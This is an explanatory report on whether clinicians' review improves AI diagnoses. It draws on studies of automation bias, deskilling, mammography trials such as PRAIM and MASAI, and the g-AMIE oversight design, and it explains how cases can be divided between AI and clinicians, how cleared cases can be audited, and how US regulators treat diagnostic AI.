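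The same researchers now use AI agents to find and analyze new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover 420 papers on generative AI in all fields. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. Those experiments can show that AI helps people, but not that people improve on the AI's own results. The agents may also have made errors, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

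A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies compared clinicians using AI with clinicians alone and AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* attributes a review of that size to Liu and colleagues. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion article in Hindustan Times, reports that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI. Medical Economics adds that the teams were, on average, no better than the AI alone. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. If that holds generally, having a doctor approve finished AI diagnoses works less well than having the doctor weigh the AI's output alongside their own assessment.

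In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses, whereas information about the patient's history did. One reason was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. Another was that they treated the two opinions as independent, although both came from the same image. If a radiologist and a program both mistake the same shadow for pneumonia, their agreement adds little evidence. The researchers concluded that, unless a hospital can correct these mistakes, it should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

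In ordinary practice, the effect of AI on radiologists can be too small to measure. In *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, Allegretto reports results from Johns Hopkins, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Before the hospital introduced the AI system Transpara, radiologists recalled 12.3% of 21,630 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000. Afterwards, they recalled 12.8% of 24,520 women and found 7.0 per 1,000. Neither difference was statistically significant. But with so few cancers, the true effect on detection could range from about one fewer to almost two more per 1,000.

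In the Johns Hopkins study, Transpara missed 15 of the 171 cancers in the second period, by rating the examination low-risk or marking the wrong place. The detection rate of 7.0 per 1,000 works out to about 171 cancers, so the radiologists must have found those 15 without the program's help. A hospital that relied on Transpara alone would have missed them. The published figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists missed that the program would have caught.

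In two experiments, physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but the size of the gap differed. In the first, cited by epocrates, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, and physicians using it had 76%. The second was Brodeur and colleagues' experiment with five treatment cases. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports that o1-preview scored 41 percentage points higher than GPT-4 alone, 41.9 points higher than physicians using GPT-4, and 48.4 points higher than physicians using ordinary resources. Physicians using GPT-4 therefore scored about 6.5 points higher than those using ordinary resources and about 1 point lower than GPT-4 alone.

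### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer, and it lowers c. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
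|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions in the set of 40 were 70% accurate. With the table's figures, the review formula gives an accuracy of about 62% after review by inexperienced radiologists and 71% after review by very experienced ones. So the least experienced group lowered accuracy considerably, and only the most experienced group raised it, slightly.

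The run of correct answers at the start may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, and real programs make different mistakes from those a researcher invents. But clinic staff who use a generally reliable program get the same kind of encouragement for months.

The harm is greatest when the clinician's first diagnosis was correct. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, uses the term "false conflict error" for cases where the AI wrongly contradicts a clinician, who then gives up a correct diagnosis. The commentary cites a claim that AI support cut the accuracy of high-performing clinicians by almost half. A loss that large can't be typical, because AI improved people's results on average in the pooled experiments, but an average gain can include large losses for the best clinicians.

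### Algorithm aversion

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's correct answers, which raises r. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which named the tendency, describes experiments in which people chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or on human ones. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find some aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The 75% is a share of studies, so it doesn't show how often doctors override a correct diagnosis.

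In Sossavi and colleagues' study, reviewers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had flagged and none that a radiologist had flagged. Algorithm aversion may explain some of these dismissals, but in six of the 13 cases the reviewer didn't know that the marks came from a program. The researchers suggest that the tumours were subtle or that the program's many false alarms had overloaded the reviewers. After dismissing several false alarms, a reviewer may well dismiss the next mark too quickly, whether a program or a radiologist made it.

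Knowing who had made the first reading helped overall. The reviewers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew, and in 13.6% when they didn't. When first readings were equally wrong, they were also more likely to correct the AI's than a radiologist's. They had seen a summary of the program's typical failures beforehand, which probably helped them decide what to doubt.

Making reviewers more sceptical in general is much less useful. Suppose a reviewer corrects 20% of an AI's errors and changes 2.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and a warning about AI doubles both shares. The reviewer then makes more changes but is no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. The warning raises final accuracy from 74.3% to 78.5% if the AI is 70% accurate, but lowers it from 89.8% to 89.5% if the AI is 90% accurate.

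### Deskilling

Reviewers can also lose the skill that makes their review worthwhile. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

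That is a large drop for such a short time, and all the doctors were experienced. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have examined each patient less carefully. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how large the effect is.

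The researchers also measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they check its output. If deskilling does make doctors worse at checking, review is harder to justify. If a reviewer's c falls from 40% to 20% and r stays at 5%, the reviewer can improve only systems that are less than 80% accurate, rather than less than 89%.

People draw opposite conclusions from this risk. Emanuel and his co-authors see deskilling as one reason to expect AI alone to outperform physicians. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the American College of Physicians treats it as an ethical risk for which physicians themselves are responsible. But Emanuel also told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks, so some doctors will have to keep practising without it.

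### The case for leaving the physician out

Emanuel, a bioethicist, wrote the JAMA essay with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is partly a response to Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. In a recent book, Wachter predicted that physicians aided by AI would provide the best care, and that AI-only care would be medicine's "economy class".

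The essay claims that language models already equal or beat physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. It then applies Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that involving people worsens the results of an AI that outperforms them. It concludes that AI alone will give better care than physicians with AI, and that AI could be ready to work without them in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

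The first step depends on the comparisons of language models with physicians on written and simulated cases. The models did better in these comparisons, but the physicians often had to work without their usual tools. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and they cite a few recent studies in which physicians did as well as AI or better, for instance with unusual forms of a disease. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together.

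They treat older studies inconsistently. epocrates reports that they set aside a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the comparison in which physicians lowered GPT-4's score from 92% to 76% also used a model that has since been replaced. A newer model would probably score higher on its own, but the GPT-4 experiment doesn't show how well physicians would work with it.

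The second step has better support, but only as a claim about averages. Vaccaro and colleagues' results varied widely between experiments, and over 95% of the systems they studied left the final decision to a person who had received the AI's input. Their later analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for clinicians to work with AI, treats poor collaboration as a design problem that developers could solve. The experiments therefore support the claim that a typical review worsens the results of an AI that outperforms the reviewer, but not the claim that every form of review would.

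Neal Khosla and his father Vinod Khosla, two of the essay's authors, would profit if its prediction came true. Neal runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's central claim plausible, responds that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That may be true, but it is a reason to check those essays more carefully too.

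### The replies

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, questions whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," he says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. According to TecnoAndroid, he also objects that many of the studies were simulations, some were not blinded, and not all of them support the essay. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay is a forecast about the next four. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but in making it he concedes that present evidence doesn't establish the claim.

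The American College of Physicians published an ethics paper two weeks after the essay, though not as a direct reply. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the paper asks physicians to use independent clinical judgement and keeps to the College's earlier view that AI should only support that judgement. This position on how physicians should behave doesn't address whether their judgement would make a given AI diagnosis more accurate.

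Wachter accepts more of the essay than either organisation does. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who quote Wachter as agreeing that AI will often outperform physicians "given a curated set of facts", and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. He disagrees partly about the curated facts, because in practice someone has to draw the important details out of a patient who doesn't know which ones matter.

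A reader's comment below Prasad's post extends this objection. In the studies where physicians added nothing, an expert had already checked and edited every case, so the record contained no false statements to notice. In a real clinic, an old misdiagnosis may have been copied from note to note for years, and a physician who talks to the patient might catch it. This would raise c for errors of a kind that the experiments left out. The argument is plausible, but the comment gives no data on how often physicians catch such errors.

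Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply by citing a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which the AI questioned patients online to gather information. They write that the physicians made worse treatment recommendations than the AI, even though they had access to the AI's recommendations. Of the evidence in the debate, this study comes closest to testing review on real patients.

The study has several weaknesses. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which appears to discuss the same study, points out that it covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints in a virtual urgent care service. The AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, so the comparison may leave out many of the patients for whom a physician was most useful. The experts who judged the recommendations were not blinded. Physicians had access to the AI's advice, but any who never looked at it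 were working alone rather than reviewing it.

Wachter also argues that physicians do much besides diagnose, such as explaining a poor prognosis. He compares them to doormen, who kept their jobs after the invention of automatic doors because they also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That figure covers doctors' ordinary work, so it doesn't show how much harm they would do as reviewers of AI.

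The doorman comparison has little bearing on review, because a physician can explain a diagnosis and comfort the patient without the power to change the diagnosis. Prasad suggests that AI and a kind local nurse might provide this part of cancer care better than an oncologist in a distant clinic.

Ranji notes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, and have learned that better scores don't always lead to healthier patients. This problem affects both sides, since most studies of medical AI also measure processes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually judged success by short-term task performance and seldom by patient outcomes.

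Ranji gives the Kenyan trial as an example. He reads it as showing better records but no effect on treatment failure, although the trial did not rule out a benefit. The trial can't show whether a clinician's review helps, because it had no group of patients whom the AI diagnosed without a clinician.

To find out whether review helps patients, researchers would have to assign them at random to AI diagnosis with or without a clinician's review, then follow their health. Emanuel told Southwick that few such real-life tests exist, mainly because nobody has settled how to regulate autonomous AI, who is liable for its mistakes and how to pay for it.

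## How can cases be divided between AI and clinicians?

A clinic can have clinicians review only some of the AI's results. It can let the AI decide the clearest cases and leave the rest to clinicians, or check a sample of results afterwards. In a large Swedish breast screening trial, dividing the work between AI and radiologists led to more cancers being found with 44% fewer readings by radiologists, although a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

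### Deferral with two thresholds

A program that defers uncertain cases to a clinician can use two thresholds. It clears patients who score below the lower threshold, refers those who score above the upper one for further tests, and leaves the rest for the clinician to decide. AITIC, the Spanish mammography trial, used only a lower threshold. The Stanford calculation in which a specialist checked IDx-DR's positive results in effect did the same.

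The best thresholds depend on the cost of a miss (M), a false alarm (F) and a clinician's reading (R). Suppose that the score q is the probability that the patient has the disease. Clearing the patient then costs qM on average, and referring the patient costs (1 − q)F. Asking a clinician who is always right costs R. The cheapest choice is to:

- clear the patient if q < R / M
- refer the patient if q > 1 − R / F
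- ask the clinician otherwise.

If a clinician's reading has a weight of 1, a false alarm 10 and a miss 1,000, the AI should clear patients whose probability of disease is below 0.1% and refer those above 90%. If clinicians are scarce, each reading has a higher weight, so the thresholds move closer together and the AI decides more cases.

Clinicians also make mistakes, which can change the thresholds a lot. Suppose the clinician misses 10% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones. The lower threshold rises to about 0.17%, and the upper one falls from 90% to about 8%. For a patient with an 80% probability of disease, asking this clinician carries an 8% chance of a miss, with an average loss of 80 units. Referring the patient directly carries a 20% chance of a false alarm, with an average loss of only 2 units. Real clinicians probably miss fewer of the obvious cases,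 so the best upper threshold would be higher than 8%.

The calculation also assumes that 2 in 100 patients with a score of 2% are ill. The Swiss comparison of mammography machines found that scores can shift with the make of machine, which would move patients across both thresholds. A program can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, in which case it will not refer the patient to a clinician.

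### A safety net for the radiologist

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested deferral on stored German mammograms. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study. The researchers chose thresholds to meet a target sensitivity and specificity, which implies a judgment about how serious each kind of error is, though they did not state one. In their main setting, 97% of cancers in the development data scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of normal mammograms scored below the upper one.

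The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Deferral, clearing the most | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
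| Deferral, clearing the fewest | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than the radiologist, but together they did better than either alone. The AI was very accurate on the mammograms with extreme scores, and the radiologist decided the ones that were difficult for the AI.

The data included only cancers that double reading had found, so the study could not count those that both readers had missed. It was also a simulation, in which every confident AI result took effect. In practice, Vara's software uses the upper threshold for a safety net. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If she judges an image normal but the software scores it as highly suspicious, an alert marks the area and prompts her to reconsider. She can reject the alert. Because it comes after her own reading, it should cause less automation bias than a suggestion she sees at the start.

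### PRAIM: radiologists chose when to use the AI

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed the use of Vara's software at 12 German screening sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. At least one author is affiliated with Vara. The PRAIM study covered 463,094 women, of whom the researchers analysed 461,818. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could use either Vara's viewer or the site's existing one. Vara's viewer tagged unsuspicious examinations as normal and provided the safety net. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used Vara's viewer.

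After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of the increase came from cancers in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but this difference could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters a lot because the radiologists decided which examinations went into which group. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before opening an image. Some read the tagged examinations quickly in Vara's viewer, then went back to their old software for the rest for practical reasons, such as the lack of a zoom function in Vara's viewer at first. This left the control group with more of the suspicious mammograms.

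| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The researchers discovered the problem while collecting data and changed their analysis plan. For each examination, they estimated the probability of its being in the AI group, based on who read it and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group. This adjustment changed the recall rate with AI from 16% higher than without it to 2.5% lower, so the finding on recalls depends almost entirely on the statistical model.

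The model may not have removed all of the bias, because it distinguished only between examinations with and without a normal tag. Among those without one, the software rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have had slightly more cancers to find. Differences between the radiologists at each site, which the model does allow for, could also explain that gap. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a sham intervention, the difference was only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%.

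The safety net provides more direct evidence of a benefit. It alerted radiologists to 2,233 examinations they had judged normal. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist may have flagged some of them independently. Still, the 204 cancers are about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

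The normal tags may have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, a rate that would have meant 36 in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, or to radiologists switching viewers when a tagged image looked odd. Even so, the software could miss more than 20 cancers if it cleared these examinations alone, as Vara's software may now do in Europe.

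### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this kind of selection by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, the AI system Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

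Transpara also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the overall score from the start but were instructed to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading. The researchers wanted the score to lead radiologists to dismiss more false alarms among low-risk images and search high-risk ones more thoroughly.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

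| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit is within the 20% noninferiority margin, so the trial shows that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse by this measure. It does not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although Lund University's headline says "Fewer missed cancer cases".

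The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the proportion of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening (338/420 with AI and 262/355 without). If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Most of these would probably have otherwise surfaced at the next screen or later, and some might never have caused harm.

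The kinds of cancer found are mostly reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade cancers in situ, the type least likely to become dangerous. The next screening round should show whether earlier detection leads to fewer advanced cancers.

Radiologists remained important even for examinations with the highest AI scores. Hernström and colleagues asked them to recall the roughly 1% of women with the most suspicious examinations unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. Recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 made, and it is unknown how many more cancers those recalls would have found.

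In MASAI, radiologists read fewer images and had AI support for the ones they did read. The trial therefore can't show how many cancers they would have found if the software had only chosen which images needed a second reader.

### An AI that takes the history and waits for approval

A clinic can also divide the steps of a single consultation between AI and a clinician. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that questions the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or individual advice. A separate program checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. g-AMIE then drafts a message to the patient and a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A physician later reads the conversation, edits the drafts, and either approves the message or arranges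 a follow-up.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, and each scenario went to g-AMIE and to two comparison groups. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Both groups had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them.

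| Who took the history | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Kept to the rule against advice | Message approved, with or without edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Primary care physicians | 53.3% | 71.7% | 80.0% |

A language model scored the diagnoses in the table, but independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses highest.

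The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13, whereas they improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12. This fits the pattern that review helps less when the first answer is better, though very good drafts also have more room to get worse than to improve. The reviewers did catch invented or forgotten details. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The ratings may not fully reflect the value of such corrections.

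Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation. However, the consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study, and typing is slower than talking. In this study, g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the other groups', probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, physicians said reviewing was hard work.

A study with simulated patients also cannot show the harm caused by delay, which may be the main risk of this arrangement. An actor playing a patient with chest pain will not get worse while waiting for a physician to approve the message, or misread it and stay at home. Some of the physicians wanted easier ways to contact the patient directly or arrange urgent care. The clinicians in the comparison groups had not been trained to take a history without giving advice, so the study probably underestimates them. Alphabet, Google's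 parent company, funded the study.

### Auditing cleared cases

If no clinician reads the cleared cases before the results take effect, a clinic can still have someone read a random sample afterwards. The difficulty is that misses are rare, so a small sample will usually contain none. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for the miss rate:

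p ≈ 3 / n

With no misses in 1,200 audited cases, the clinic can be 95% confident that the miss rate among cleared cases is below 3/1,200, or 0.25%. One miss would raise that limit to about 4.7/1,200, or 0.4%, so the clinic would need a larger sample to show that the rate is below 0.25%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases to audit if none is a miss | Cases to audit if one is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
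| 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 24,000 |

Auditing more than the minimum number of cases is sensible. If a program's true miss rate is 0.1%, an audit of 1,200 cases has about a 70% chance of finding at least one miss. The clinic then couldn't rule out a miss rate of 0.25%, even though the true rate is well below that.

Whether 0.25% is good enough depends on how common the disease is. In PRAIM, screening found cancer in about 6.2 women per 1,000, and the software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If 0.25% of those were missed cancers, the software would miss 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, nearly a quarter of the number that screening found. Showing that it misses no more than 2% of cancers would require auditing about 13,700 normal-tagged examinations without finding a single miss. PRAIM's radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds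 on a normal-tagged examination, so the audit would take about 150 hours of reading.

The auditors will overlook some misses too. If they spot only 80% of them, a clean audit of 1,200 cases rules out only rates above about 0.31%. They will probably overlook more if they know the AI has already cleared the image, so a clinic should mix the audit cases with ordinary ones. It should also check cancer registries for patients whose disease was found later, because even a careful auditor cannot see some tumours.

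A clinic can find more misses with the same effort by auditing more of the cases that scored just below the threshold, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall miss rate. It still needs to audit some cases with very low scores, or it will never find the program's most confident errors.

Auditing 100 cases a month covers 1,200 a year, but a month with no misses found rules out only miss rates above 3%. A program that suddenly gets worse could therefore go unnoticed for some time. One solution is to check every case at first and sample later, as in Utah's staged review, and to return to full checking after a software update or equipment change.

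### The cases left for clinicians

When AI takes the easy cases, the cases left for clinicians take longer on average. PRAIM's radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The tagged examinations made up 59% of the AI group, but removing them would save only about 46% of the reading time. A radiologist who used to read about 71 examinations an hour would read about 54. A hospital that sets targets by the number of examinations would have to lower those targets.

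Disease also becomes more common among the remaining cases. Without the normal-tagged examinations, the share of women with a detected cancer in PRAIM would rise from 0.6% to 1.4%. As in AITIC, this may make radiologists more alert, but a day without easy images may be more tiring. Neither PRAIM nor MASAI measured fatigue. The simulation by Leibig and colleagues could not capture either effect because it used decisions that radiologists had made while reading the full mix of cases.

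Clinicians can also appear to get worse when AI takes over the easy cases, even if their skill has not changed. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 healthy women's mammograms and raises false alarms for 1% of the 600 easy ones and 10% of the 400 difficult ones. Her overall false-alarm rate is 4.6%. If AI clears the easy ones, her rate rises to 10%. A manager who compares the two figures might blame deskilling or carelessness, so performance standards have to change along with the case mix.

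A radiologist's skill may also decline if she reads fewer examinations. With the 44% reduction in reading found in MASAI, a radiologist who used to read 5,000 examinations a year would read about 2,800, unless the hospital divided the work among fewer radiologists.

Trainees have a different problem, because they need to see many normal images to learn how much healthy people vary. They would still see plenty, since more than 98% of women whose PRAIM examinations had no normal tag had no detected cancer. But the software rated those images as less clearly normal, so a trainee who saw only them might misjudge what is normal and call back too few women or too many. Teaching hospitals could have trainees read a random selection of cleared images. The audit sample would work well if an experienced radiologist also reads every image in it.

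## What do regulators allow AI to diagnose without a clinician?

Regulators in the United States and Europe allow AI to diagnose without a clinician only for a few narrow tasks, such as finding diabetic eye disease in photographs or clearing normal chest X-rays. They have not settled how to treat language models, which can suggest a diagnosis for almost any complaint. Utah has gone further by letting companies test AI that prescribes, and in some cases diagnoses, with less human review at each stage.

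### Authorising a device and licensing a doctor

Regulators authorise a diagnostic device only for a stated use. IDx-DR, for example, is authorised to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The maker can run a trial of almost exactly that task.

A medical licence authorises a person to practise and sets few limits on the tasks they perform. A licensed American doctor may diagnose any disease, including ones that never came up in an examination. The licensing board relies on years of training and supervised practice to predict how the doctor will handle new cases, and it can withdraw the licence if the prediction is wrong. US states license doctors, and the FDA authorises devices.

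A general-purpose language model fits neither system well, partly because no trial could cover every complaint a patient might type. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such products accept open-ended questions, can answer similar questions differently, and change whenever the maker updates the underlying model or its instructions.

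A licence could cover a wide range of complaints, but examination results probably predict a model's performance in practice less well than a person's. Models that did very well on written scenarios were of little help when members of the public consulted them. A company can also replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little in the year after passing an examination.

*Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes a proposal by Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues for a pathway for clinical AI modeled on physician licensing, with rigorous training before release. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers its title question with "Not AI". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bressman wants to test software the way boards test doctors, whereas the AMA objects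 to giving software a doctor's legal status.

### IDx-DR and the devices that followed

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The decision created a legal category for retinal diagnostic software. Makers in this category must supply accuracy data from the expected conditions of use and provide training for the people who take the photographs.

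Later devices, such as EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, had an easier path because they only had to show that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market that did the same job. Software for a quite different diagnosis, such as skin cancer, could not use IDx-DR as its precedent and would have to start again.

### Software that advises a doctor

Some diagnostic software needs no FDA authorisation at all. Congress exempted it in 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. The software has to meet four conditions:

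- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

A program that reads a doctor's notes and lists possible diagnoses with its reasons may therefore reach the market without FDA review. If the same program gave its diagnosis directly to patients, it would fail the third condition. Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, even if a radiologist checks every result. Autonomous diagnosis cannot qualify, because the exemption assumes that a professional will review the software's output before it reaches the patient.

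Until the 2026 revision, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a choice of recommendations. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules if software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the agency otherwise keeps its basic distinction between exempt software and devices.

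The fourth condition depends on whether a doctor can check the reasoning, not on whether the doctor does. Automation bias affects even very experienced doctors, and a language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis. The software that gets the least scrutiny before sale therefore relies most on doctors to check it in use.

### The FDA's "competency" approach

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The FDA states on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. The paper contains 26 questions for the public, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026).

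The paper sorts software functions on two scales. The first runs from only informing, to directing someone's action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of the low end of the first scale and prescribing medication as an example of the high end. One open question is whether adding "talk to your doctor" to a chatbot's answer makes it less directive.

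For testing before sale, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors train and qualify. It would have two steps:

1. Benchmarking would test the product's clinical knowledge, safety and communication on standard sets of cases, without patients.
2. Clinical confirmation would check it in realistic conditions. The maker might run it on old patient records, have it interview actors, or run it silently alongside normal care, as the NHS did with chest X-ray software. For some products it would need a prospective study.

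The second step matters more for diagnosis, because language models already do well on written cases. The FDA has not decided how large these studies should be or what they should measure.

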